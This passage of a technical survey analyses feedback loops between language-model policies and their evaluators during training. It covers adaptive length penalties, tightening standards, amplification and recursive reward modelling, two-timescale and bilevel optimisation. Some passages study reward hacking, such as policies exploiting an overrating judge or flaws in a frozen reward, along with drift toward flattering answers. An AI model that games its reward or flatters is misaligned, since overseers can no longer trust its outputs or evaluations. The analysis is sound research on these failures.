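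$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\!\big(0,\; \lambda_t + \eta\,(\mathrm{acc}_t - \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ref}})\big),$$

and each answer loses $\lambda_t$ per token. The coefficient accumulates past differences, so one has to know both the policy and $\lambda_t$ to predict the next round.

In another experiment, DeepScaleR-1.5B was trained with a starting penalty of $\lambda_0 = 0.001$ per token. At that value, a right answer of 2,000 tokens scores −1 and an immediate wrong answer scores about 0, so a policy under a fixed penalty of this size would score highest by not reasoning. With a static penalty, accuracy collapsed after about 100 steps. With the adaptive penalty, average length fell from about 5,000 tokens to between 1,500 and 2,000 and stayed there, while accuracy fell by less than 4 percentage points.

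This result depended on two settings:

| Reference accuracy | $\eta$ | Penalty coefficient | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.001 | reaches zero by about step 100 | settles at 1,500 to 2,000 tokens |
| 0.62 | 0.0001 | falls too slowly | collapses into very short answers |
| 0.62 | 0.01 | jumps between spikes and zero | shortens more slowly, then settles |
| 0.7 | 0.001 | reaches zero within 10 steps | settles while answers are still long |
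| 0.5 | 0.001 | rises until about step 120 | collapses into very short answers |

Small steps usually help a loop converge, but the slowest adjustment caused a collapse here because the penalty started far above the level the policy could tolerate. If accuracy is 0.1 below the reference, a penalty coefficient of 0.001 takes one step to reach zero with $\eta = 0.01$, ten steps with $\eta = 0.001$ and a hundred with $\eta = 0.0001$. In a hundred steps the policy can lose its ability to reason, and removing the penalty afterwards does not restore it. Su and Cardie therefore recommend choosing $\eta$ so that the penalty can reach zero within about ten steps. According to Bahrpeyma, the general relationship between the speed of reward adaptation and the learner's stability is unresolved.

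In the successful run, the loop settled with the penalty at zero. When $\lambda = 0$ and accuracy is at or slightly below the reference, length influences training only through any effect it has on correctness. Policies with many different answer lengths can meet this condition, so the final length depends on how fast the policy shortened its answers before the penalty reached zero. This is why the answers stayed so long with a reference accuracy of 0.7.

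*Leash* (2025) instead adjusts the penalty coefficient by comparing measured length with a fixed target, such as 4,000 tokens. The penalty rose over roughly the first 100 steps, then declined as answers approached the target. This rule sets the length in advance, but it does not relax when accuracy falls.

### Standards that only tighten

A standard that never falls cannot cycle. If it also has an upper limit, it must converge, because every bounded sequence that never decreases converges. Convergence does not guarantee that the policy can eventually meet the standard.

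*Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard* (2026) sets the target length for each problem to the length of the shortest correct answer so far. The target can only fall, and it cannot fall below zero, but a single lucky guess can set it. Suppose a policy needs about 800 tokens to solve a problem reliably, and one attempt in 2,000 guesses the right answer in 30 tokens. After 1,600 attempts, there is a 55 per cent chance that the target is 30 tokens for the rest of training.

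As a safeguard, the method applies the length penalty only when the policy's accuracy on the problem exceeds a historical estimate. If that estimate is a running average, a policy whose accuracy has levelled off will exceed it by chance in nearly half of all rounds. The penalty towards the 30-token target then keeps switching on and off, so the policy may not have converged even though the standard has.

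Noise causes a similar problem for standards of accuracy. *AALC* (2025) delays its length reward until accuracy is high enough, and it moves the target towards the best validation accuracy so far. If a policy with a true accuracy of 70 per cent is scored in 50 separate checks of 200 questions each, its best score will be about 77 per cent, so the target drifts to a level that the policy reaches only by luck. In a second version of the rule, the target always stays above the best score, by a margin that shrinks over time, so any rule that waited for the policy to reach it would never take effect.

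Developers can also tighten the standard just once. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) rewards length until validation accuracy stops improving, then replaces the bonus with a gradually increasing penalty. Because the rule never switches back, it avoids the cycle between 75 and 80 per cent, but it also cannot correct a switch that came too early.

*LEAD* (2026) tightens the target length for each problem as the model improves, but keeps the full budget of 4,000 tokens for problems the model has not solved. When the answers to a problem no longer differ much in length reward, it gives more weight to correctness. Length pressure was therefore strongest early in training, and accuracy on MATH-500 kept rising as answers became shorter.

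Lists of written criteria can tighten too. In *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), a language model compares an agent's failed and successful runs in each round and proposes new criteria that a judge could use to tell them apart. If an existing criterion gives the same verdict on nearly every run, the model replaces it with a sharper version. This keeps the criteria informative about the current agent, but if the agent returns to an old fault that the sharper version no longer covers, the judge will miss it.

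*Reward Engine* (2026) is designed to avoid such losses. It tests a reward against counterexamples before use, accepts a repair only if the reward still handles all the earlier cases, and freezes the reward while it is in use. The collection of cases can only grow, so a repair cannot reintroduce an error that an earlier case covers. The policy faces a fixed reward during each frozen period, so the loop is open, but the policy can exploit a new flaw until the next revision.

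### One planned switch or many reactive ones

In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ask when a policy is good enough to benefit from a change of reward. In their main test, a simulated robot arm has to open a cabinet. A dense reward for partial progress helps while the policy is still weak, and a reward closer to the actual task becomes useful later. To compare candidate rewards, they copy the policy at a checkpoint, train each copy briefly with a different reward, and measure all the copies on the same task.

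These comparisons were unreliable early in training. None of the comparisons at step 500 met the paper's criterion. At step 1,000, they were reliable only when each copy trained for at least 200 more steps.

Wu and colleagues then compared one planned switch after 50 steps of the dense reward with several alternatives. All averages below are over eight random seeds.

| Training on the cabinet task | Peak success | Final success |
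|---|---|---|
| task reward from the start | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| task reward, with extra training equal to the cost of comparisons | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| switch after 50 steps | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| switch after 100 steps | 0.233 | 0.089 |
| three reactive selectors | 0.051 to 0.113 | not reported |

The evidence for the planned switch is suggestive at best. The switch had a higher peak than using the task reward throughout in five of eight seeds, and the difference had a p-value of 0.305. Another table in the paper lists a peak of only 0.185 for the same kind of switch at step 50, also over eight seeds, which is hard to reconcile with 0.389. The advantage in final success looks larger and does not disappear with extra training.

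If the steps are in the same units, as they appear to be, the successful switch came long before any comparison was reliable. Wu and colleagues chose the schedule on three seeds and tested it on the other five, where it reached 0.394, compared with 0.259 for the task reward alone. This result supports the schedule, but not the claim that a developer can use comparisons at a checkpoint to decide when to switch.

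The three reactive selectors used recent measurements to choose a reward during training, and all did worse than never switching. They averaged less than one switch per run, so cycling was not the cause. Some never switched, some switched too late, and others picked a reward whose early advantage did not last. A rule that responds to ability needs a reliable measurement of it, but a weak policy provides few informative runs.

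The benefit of a planned switch also varied with the rewards and the task. Switching after 50 steps raised the peak from 0.211 to 0.639 with one set of rewards written by language models, and from 0.145 to 0.207 with another. On a ball-balancing task, every method reached the maximum score, so no switch was necessary.

### Evaluators that the policy helps to improve

In the rules above, a more able policy faces a different standard, but the evaluator itself learns nothing. A stronger policy could also help people to judge better. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed *iterated amplification* in 2018 for questions that are too hard for a person to answer alone. The person splits a question into easier ones, the current model answers those, and the person combines the answers. Training then teaches the model to give the combined answer directly, and the improved model helps with harder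 questions in the next round. If $A(M)$ denotes a person assisted by model $M$, the procedure aims for a fixed point

$$M^* = A(M^*),$$

a model that answers every question just as a person with access to that same model would.

If every question eventually breaks down into ones the person can answer alone, this fixed point is unique, and the procedure reaches it even if the update is not a contraction. The first perfect round covers the questions the person can answer alone, and each later round covers questions that need one more level of splitting. This argument fails for circular questions. If the person answers A by asking B and B by asking A, any answer is consistent as long as both questions get the same one. If the person answers A with the opposite of what the model says about B, and B with whatever it says about A, no consistent pair exists and the model cycles through four pairs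 of answers.

Errors accumulate with depth. Suppose training introduces an error in one answer in 1,000 at each level, and each answer depends on three simpler ones. The error rate is 0.1 per cent for the simplest questions, 0.4 per cent one level up, 3.9 per cent after three levels and 31 per cent after five. Asking each simpler question three times and taking the majority answer would keep the rate near 0.1 per cent if the errors were independent. With this voting, an error rate below about 12.6 per cent falls back towards 0.1 per cent over successive levels, while a higher rate grows. But three samples from one network are likely to share systematic errors, which a majority vote cannot remove.

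In the original experiments, a simple algorithm replaced the person on five tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network. The trained models performed nearly as well as models trained on known answers. These tasks have correct decompositions, so the experiments showed that the procedure can work when questions are split reliably, but did not test whether people can split them reliably.

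*Recursive reward modelling*, which Leike and colleagues proposed in the same year, uses assistance to judge work instead of to produce it. To judge a model's novels, for example, a person might use other models to summarise the plot or check the prose. Their help improves the reward model, the policy trained on it can then help judge harder tasks, and so on. The fixed point is a policy that does best as judged by a person it assists.

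This approach relies on judging being easier than producing, and its errors can do more damage than errors in amplification. Suppose the assisted judge badly overrates one response in 100. A model that imitates assisted answers, 1 per cent of which are wrong, will be wrong about 1 per cent of the time. But a policy that chooses the highest-scoring of 100 independent responses has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that the judge overrates. If the policy then helps to judge the next task, the habits that exploited the first judge become part of the second. People judging at each level can stop this only where they notice the error despite the assistance.

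### Critics corrected on checkable tasks

Some outside checks can run automatically. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, a language model released in 2025, on both problems with checkable answers and open-ended requests. On the open-ended requests, the model acted as its own critic and compared pairs of its responses against written criteria. To keep the critic accurate, the developers updated it during training with the current policy's answers to the checkable problems. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, places K2's explicit criteria alongside later designs in which the criteria adapt. One of these, EvoRubrics, trains the policy together with the model that writes the criteria.

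Purely self-judging loops have no such source of correction. K2 also differs from URPO because its checked answers come from the policy being trained, while URPO's human rankings come from fixed datasets. If K2's policy learns a new way to make wrong mathematics look convincing, the critic receives correctly labelled examples of it.

The check determines how the critic should rank answers to checkable problems. Two critics that rank all those answers the same way receive the same correction, even if they judge every poem differently. The correction's effect on judgements of poems depends on how the network generalises.

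The two-response loop from the second section gives a rough idea of how much generalisation would be enough. Suppose that the critic favours whichever of two poem styles the policy already uses more, with $a=0$, $k=3$ and $\beta=1$, so that the policy locks into one style. If training on checkable problems reduces $k$, the strength of this tendency, by more than a third, $k$ falls below 2 and the policy returns to an even mixture from any start. With a smaller reduction, the policy still locks in, even if the critic judges every mathematics problem correctly. A constant preference for one style ($a$) could survive in either case.

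The correction may also train the critic to treat length as a sign of quality. In Su and Cardie's experiments, right answers were about half as long as wrong ones, both before and after training. A critic trained on such answers could do well in mathematics by favouring short responses, then apply the same preference to essays. If the policy later stopped too early on problems it could not solve, its wrong answers would become the short ones. The same check would then train the critic to prefer long responses, and its standard for essays would reverse even though people's views about essays had not changed.

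## Update speed, averaging and reference policies

A critic that alternates between scoring long essays higher and scoring short ones higher can keep a policy switching between the two. Developers can reduce this oscillation without changing the critic by updating the policy more slowly, averaging over rounds, or choosing a different reference policy. Each method prevents only some failures, as the two-response loop shows.

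### Partial updates

Suppose that each round moves the policy only a fraction $h$ of the way to where full retraining would take it:

$$p_{t+1} = (1-h)\,p_t + h\,\sigma\big(g(p_t)/\beta\big).$$

Partial updates leave the fixed points unchanged but can change their stability. If full retraining multiplies a small deviation from a fixed point by $m$, an update that moves the policy a fraction $h$ of the way to the retrained one multiplies it by $1-h(1-m)$. With $k=-3$ and $\beta=1$, $m$ is $-1.5$ at the middle point, so the factor is $1-2.5h$ and the alternation dies out for any $h$ below 0.8. With $h=0.4$, a policy that starts at 0.90 moves to 0.57 and then to 0.50.

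With $k=3$, $m$ is 1.5 and the factor is $1+0.5h$, which is above 1 for every positive $h$. Partial updates therefore slow the policy's departure from this middle point but cannot make the point attractive. With $h=0.1$, a policy that starts at 0.51 reaches only 0.516 after ten rounds, so it can easily look converged. Under full retraining, it reaches 0.85 in the same number of rounds.

With more responses, $m$ can be a complex number, which describes a rotation as well as a change in size. A small enough $h$ then stabilises the fixed point whenever the real part of $m$ is below 1. Mirror descent is a partial update in log-probabilities, with $h=\eta\beta$, so small steps stabilise the 90 per cent preference cycle.

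Convergence also depends on how often developers deploy a new model. Anagnostides and colleagues distinguish *greedy* deployment, which releases the model after every gradient step, from *lazy* deployment, which takes several steps before each release. Lazy deployment needs less new data but damps the loop less. If each step closes 10 per cent of the remaining distance, the loop with $k=-3$ settles with up to 15 steps per release and alternates with 16 or more.

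### Averaging over rounds

Damping the policies during training is more reliable than averaging them afterwards. With $a=1$, $k=-3$ and $\beta=1$, full retraining alternates between 0.15 and 0.96, which average to 0.55, but the fixed point is 0.60. Averaging works better in a preference game without a KL penalty, where win rates are linear in the opponent's policy, because the KL-regularised step is not linear.

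When the evaluator is refit to the average of all past policies, that average follows a partial update with a shrinking $h$, because the new policy in round $t+1$ moves it by $1/(t+1)$ of the distance between them. In the same example, both the average and the current policy converge to 0.60. Pooling preference data across rounds can damp a loop in this way, but it does not prevent lock-in and can hide it for a long time. With $k=3$, $a=0$ and a start at 0.51, the average is only about 0.57 after 100 rounds.

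### Fixed and moving references

Raising $\beta$ above 1.5 stops both the alternation at $k=-3$ and the lock-in at $k=3$. Unlike a partial update, a larger $\beta$ also moves the fixed point towards the reference policy.

Developers can avoid this pull by replacing the reference with the latest policy after each round. The update then adds the reward gap to the policy's current log-odds:

$$\mathrm{logit}(p_{t+1}) = \mathrm{logit}(p_t) + g(p_t)/\beta .$$

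Now $\beta$ only affects the step size, so with a constant positive gap the probability of the preferred response approaches 1 for any $\beta$, as in the first section. With a gap of 0.4 and a starting probability of 0.50, it passes 99 per cent after 12 rounds for $\beta=1$ and after 115 rounds for $\beta=10$.

The loop can still converge if the evaluator gives lower scores to whatever the policy overproduces. With $a=0$, each round multiplies a small deviation from the middle point by $1+k/(2\beta)$, so that point is stable only for $k$ between $-4\beta$ and 0. The table compares the devices for $a=0$, with $\beta=1$ except where stated.

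| Device | $k=-3$ | $k=1$ | $k=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| full updates, fixed reference | alternates between 0.07 and 0.93 | settles at 0.5 | locks in near 0.07 or 0.93 |
| partial updates, $h=0.4$ | settles at 0.5 | settles at 0.5 | locks in, more slowly |
| fixed reference, $\beta=2$ | settles at 0.5 | settles at 0.5 | settles at 0.5 |
| reference replaced each round | settles at 0.5 | runs to 0 or 1 | runs to 0 or 1 |

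A moving reference therefore stops the alternation at $k=-3$ but prevents convergence at $k=1$. At $k=-5$ the policy also fails to converge and alternates between 0.14 and 0.86.

If a loop with a moving reference settles on a policy that still gives both responses some probability, the evaluator scores the two responses equally at that point. With $a=1$ and $k=-3$, the policy settles at a probability of 0.67, compared with 0.60 under a fixed reference. The fixed reference therefore holds back a real improvement if the evaluator is accurate, and limits the damage if it is not.

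COMAL replaces its reference only after many updates against the old one. In the two-response loop, suppose developers use partial updates until the policy settles, then replace the reference. With $a=1$ and $k=-3$, successive references are 0.50, 0.60, 0.64 and 0.655, approaching 0.67. For $a=0$, this schedule makes the middle point stable for every negative $k$, including $-5$, but it cannot prevent lock-in when $k$ is positive.

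### A fast evaluator and a slow policy

So far, the evaluator has adjusted fully to the policy before each policy step. Real training often updates both a little at a time. Let $\phi$ be the evaluator's weights and $\theta$ the policy's, with step sizes $\eta_t$ and $\varepsilon_t$:

$$\phi_{t+1} = \phi_t + \eta_t\,\big[H(\phi_t,\theta_t) + \text{noise}\big], \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \varepsilon_t\,\big[F(\phi_t,\theta_t) + \text{noise}\big].$$

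If the policy's steps are much smaller than the evaluator's, the policy hardly moves while the evaluator settles. The evaluator then stays close to its best fit, $\lambda(\theta)$, and the policy behaves almost as if developers refitted the evaluator completely before every step. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) presents this approach as an alternative to running an inner procedure to near-convergence at every step of an outer one.

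The classical theory, called *two-timescale stochastic approximation*, requires three things of the step sizes. Each sequence must have an infinite sum, so that training can cover any distance. The squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise averages out. Finally, $\varepsilon_t/\eta_t$ must go to zero. The evaluator must also have a single best fit for every fixed policy. *Convergence Rate in Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation with State (Time)-Dependence* (2025) also assumes that this fit changes at most in proportion to the change in the policy.

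These conditions ensure that the evaluator keeps up with the policy, but the policy must still converge when trained against $\lambda(\theta)$. With a fixed reference and $k=3$, updating the policy slowly and the evaluator quickly produces the same lock-in as partial updates.

*Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the fast variable tracks its target even when successive samples depend on each other, as they do when an agent acts in an environment. The proof divides time into stretches long enough for the fast variable to get close to its target, then shows that the variable stays close from one stretch to the next.

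The evaluator always lags slightly behind its moving target. This lag is proportional to $\varepsilon/\eta$, where $\varepsilon$ is the policy's step size and $\eta$ is the evaluator's, while sampling noise causes an error proportional to $\sqrt{\eta}$. *Non-Expansive Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2026) identifies the condition that balances them: the lag is no larger than the noise if $\varepsilon^2/\eta^3$ stays bounded. If this ratio grows without bound, the lag limits the rate of convergence. Choosing $\eta_t=t^{-2/3}$ and $\varepsilon_t=1/t$ keeps the ratio at 1, and makes the policy's step one tenth of the evaluator's after 1,000 updates and one hundredth after a million.

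Averaging can also reduce the noise. *Fast Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2024) replaces the raw samples in both updates with running estimates, and proves that the mean squared errors fall in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of updates. At that rate, reducing the squared error a hundredfold takes 100 times as many updates, compared with 1,000 times as many at a rate of $t^{-2/3}$.

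Many training runs keep the learning rates roughly constant, and then some error always remains. In *The Bias of Nonlinear Two-Time-scale Stochastic Approximation under Constant Step-Sizes* (2026), the influence of the starting point decays geometrically, but a steady-state error persists, and the fast variable's lag adds to the slow variable's error. *Stationary Bias and Extrapolation in Nonlinear Two-Timescale Stochastic Approximation* (2026) treats fluctuations and limited timescale separation as distinct causes of the error. A smaller $\eta$ reduces the fluctuations, and a smaller $\varepsilon/\eta$ increases the separation. With no bounds on the variables, the analysis also needs a global stability condition to rule out divergence.

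#### Reversing the speeds

With a fixed reference, the two-response loop also converges if the evaluator, rather than the policy, updates slowly. Suppose the policy retrains fully each round while the evaluator moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way to its new scores. With $k=-3$ and $\beta=1$, each round multiplies a small deviation by $1-2.5\eta$, so small deviations shrink when $\eta$ is below 0.8, the same threshold as before. The fixed points are also the same, as long as neither update accounts for its effect on the other.

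When the reference policy moves, it matters whether the policy or the evaluator adjusts faster. The policy cannot be the faster one, because under constant scores it moves towards certainty instead of settling at a best response. If the evaluator adjusts fully before each policy step, each round reverses the direction of a small deviation and halves its size. If the evaluator moves only 10 per cent of the way, the policy trains on outdated scores and overshoots. It then oscillates with a period of about 16 rounds, and the oscillations shrink by only about 5 per cent per round.

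Updating two variables at different speeds does not stabilise every loop. Take two numbers $x$ and $y$ with the simultaneous updates $x \leftarrow x-\varepsilon y$ and $y \leftarrow y+\eta x$. Each round rotates the pair around zero and multiplies its distance from zero, suitably scaled, by $\sqrt{1+\varepsilon\eta}$, which is above 1 for any ratio of the step sizes. For any fixed $x$ other than zero, $y$ grows in magnitude forever, which violates the requirement that the fast variable have a resting point. *Bilevel Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2026) plots a one-step decision problem in which simultaneous updates also cycle, even with different speeds, but converge once the leader's gradient includes the follower's response.

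### When the slower side leads

Speed has another effect if the slower side chooses its action based on the results it gets after the other side has responded. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) study platforms that classify people who adapt their behaviour to the classifier, in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* Earlier work treated the platform as the Stackelberg leader and assumed that people responded immediately.

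Zrnic and colleagues let both sides learn. In each *epoch*, the slower side updates once, and the faster side then updates many times until it is close to its best response, so the slower side faces the leader's problem. If spammers change their emails once a week and the filter retrains every few hours, the clicks a spammer gets that week depend on the retrained filter, not the filter in place when the spammer wrote the emails.

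Zrnic and colleagues prove that when a platform and its users update at different speeds, they reach the equilibrium in which the slower side leads. The result assumes that the speeds differ enough, that best responses are unique and that the users' learning algorithms have no regret. The slower side must also search for the action that works best once the other side has responded, because following only its immediate gradient does not make it a leader, however slow it is.

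Both sides prefer the equilibrium in which the users lead when the classifier is a logistic regression, the true labels are fixed and the users want high predictions.

Slowing policy updates in a preference loop can therefore change the policy's incentives as well as its stability. If developers release policies slowly and keep the ones with the best ratings after annotators have adapted, they select for the foresighted result in the earlier flattery example, where nearly every answer became flattering.

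### Guarantees for training both together

*Bilevel optimisation* covers problems in which one objective depends on the solution of another. Four algorithms show what researchers can prove when both levels learn. *A Two-Timescale Stochastic Algorithm Framework for Bilevel Optimization* (Hong, Wai and colleagues, 2020) analyses TTSA, a general single-loop method. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (Shen, Yang and Chen, 2024) proposes PBRL, and *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) proposes AIHF. The fourth algorithm, BLPO, is by Prakash and colleagues.

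| Method | Setting and main assumptions | Error after $K$ iterations | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTSA | smooth objectives; strongly convex inner problem | $K^{-2/5}$ for a weakly convex outer problem | near-stationary point |
| PBRL | regularised policy; smooth objectives; near-optimal policy for each reward | squared gradient of order $\lambda/K$, plus the inner solver's error | stationary point of a penalised problem |
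| AIHF | fixed human data; KL penalty to the initial policy | squared gradient of order $K^{-1/2}$ | stationary point |
| BLPO | linear critic; smooth objectives | squared gradient of order $1/K$, plus an approximation error | near-stationary point, with high probability |

At a stationary point, no small change improves the objective to first order. It can be a poor local optimum or a saddle point.

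#### TTSA

In each iteration, TTSA takes one noisy gradient step on the inner problem and a smaller one on the outer problem. The outer step uses an estimate of the total gradient, as foresighted training does. If the outer problem is also strongly convex, the squared distance to the optimum falls as $K^{-2/3}$, where $K$ is the number of iterations.

Hong and colleagues also prove convergence to a global optimum in one case, an actor-critic method with linear function approximation. After $K$ iterations, the gap in expected reward between the method's policy and the best policy falls as $K^{-1/4}$, so reducing the gap tenfold takes about 10,000 times as many iterations.

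#### PBRL

Shen and colleagues treat the reward as the leader and the policy as the follower, as in PARL. A policy's expected return is not a convex function of the policy, so they avoid differentiating its best response. They minimise

$$f(\phi,\theta) + \lambda\,\Big(\max_{\theta'} V_{\phi}(\theta') - V_{\phi}(\theta)\Big),$$

where $f$ is the reward model's loss on comparisons of the policy's behaviour and $V_\phi(\theta)$ is the policy's value under the current reward. The bracket measures how far the policy falls short of the best one. If $f$ stays between $-1$ and 1, keeping the shortfall below 0.01 at a global minimum calls for a $\lambda$ of about 200. The largest permitted step shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$, so a stricter requirement slows training.

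The theorem assumes either that decisions have no later consequences or that every policy can eventually get from any state to any other. A language model that writes token by token violates the second condition, because it can never return to a shorter text. Treating the whole response as a single action meets the first condition, but it makes the set of actions astronomically large.

PBRL also needs a nearly optimal policy for the current reward at every iteration, which is a full reinforcement-learning problem in itself.

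Shen and colleagues tested PBRL on ten random games with 100 states. The leader earned more than under independent training, in which each player follows only its own immediate gradient. They also compared PBRL with the original method for learning from human preferences on the Atari game Seaquest, using preferences derived from the game's score. Both methods ended at about the same level, but the original method was less stable. PBRL had an advantage on two other games.

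#### AIHF

AIHF learns one reward model from human demonstrations and comparisons. Each iteration improves the policy under the current reward, then takes one gradient step on the reward model. That step raises the reward of a demonstration, lowers the reward of a sample from the current policy, and improves the fit to a recorded comparison.

Only the policy's sample creates a loop, because the human data are fixed. With two responses, let $d$ be the share of demonstrations that give the first one. The demonstrations' part of the gradient with respect to the reward gap is $d-p$. If the policy gives the first response more often than the demonstrators do, the update lowers that response's reward. This feedback resembles a negative $k$, so small enough reward steps can prevent overshooting. If the demonstrations have no weight, the two levels separate and the method becomes ordinary RLHF with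 a single reward fit.

With reward steps proportional to $K^{-1/2}$, the average gap over the run between the policy's log-probabilities and those of the best policy for the current reward is of order $K^{-1/2}$. The average squared gradient of the reward objective falls at the same rate, so the gradient's length falls only as $K^{-1/4}$.

In tests with Pythia models of 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, Li and colleagues found that AIHF scored higher than RLHF. The 1-billion-parameter policy also stayed closer to the starting model with AIHF than with RLHF. But AIHF also trains the reward model on demonstrations, which the RLHF baseline does not, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of updating the reward and policy together.

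#### BLPO

In BLPO, the evaluator is a critic that predicts the current policy's future reward. The task's reward is fixed, but the critic's target changes with the policy. The policy is the leader, and the critic takes many update steps for each policy update.

If the critic is linear in fixed features and those features vary enough, its loss is strongly convex, so it has one best fit. The step sizes in the theorem depend on the condition number $\kappa_c$, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of this loss. The policy's step size is of order $1/\kappa_c^3$, so a condition number of 100 implies a step size of one millionth, up to constants.

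To compute the policy's total gradient, BLPO approximates the inverse of the critic's second-derivative matrix using a random sample of the matrix's columns. More iterations cannot remove the error this introduces. To guarantee a gradient below $\epsilon$, the theorem requires a number of columns on the order of the matrix's dimension times $(2/\epsilon)^4$. For $\epsilon=0.1$, $(2/\epsilon)^4$ is 160,000, so the theorem requires more columns than the matrix has unless the hidden constant is tiny. The guarantee therefore gives little support for using the small samples that make the method fast.

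Prakash and colleagues tested BLPO on eight simulated control tasks with 15 random seeds each, and it matched or outperformed PPO. The critics were neural networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, so they violated the linearity assumption. Applying the method to RLHF remains future work.

#### What large networks violate

The hardest requirement to meet is that each policy has a single best evaluator. Swapping two hidden units of a neural network, together with their connections, changes its weights but not its outputs, so a best fit usually has many equivalent copies. These copies are harmless in themselves, but they violate strong convexity, and networks can also have minima that give different outputs. Training only the last layer, as Gauthier and colleagues did, can restore convexity, but the evaluator then cannot learn new features.

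The smoothness constants, which set the permitted step sizes, are also unknown for large models. Developers choose learning rates by experiment, and a rate that works is only weak evidence that the theorem's conditions hold.

### Measurements during training

In *Visualising Policy-Reward Interplay to Inform Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation of Large Language Models* (2025), Galatolo, Dai and colleagues tracked the weights of a policy and its reward model over repeated rounds. They used Llama 3.2 1B and a public set of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. In each round, they trained the policy, had a judge compare pairs of its new responses, and updated the reward model on the results. The original fine-tuned model was the reference throughout.

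They compared online DPO, which trains on fresh pairs ranked during training, with RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO. They had also tried PPO, but the policy easily collapsed into producing only end-of-text markers. Online DPO followed a steadier path. They shifted, scaled and rotated the paths of the policy and reward model to match as closely as possible. The remaining mismatch was 0.767 for online DPO and 0.832 for RLOO, where 0 means identical shapes. With both methods, the correlation between policy and reward-model weights rose and fell. For online DPO, it started at 0.18 and peaked at 0.31.

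The updates to the policy and the reward model were nearly perpendicular throughout. Galatolo and colleagues attribute this to the models' different objectives, but the angle is weak evidence of how strongly the two models depend on each other. Two random directions in 10,000 dimensions are typically about half a degree from perpendicular. A small change in the reward model can also have a large effect on the policy, whatever the angle between their updates.

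Successive policy updates in the runs were similar to each other. In a loop that alternates, like the one with $k=-3$, they would point in opposite directions. The runs therefore showed no sign of alternating from round to round, though a slow drift, a long cycle or lock-in could also produce similar successive updates. Estimating $\kappa$ directly would require refitting the same reward model on samples from two different policies and comparing the two sets of scores on the same responses, with enough repeated fits to separate the policies' effect from sampling noise.
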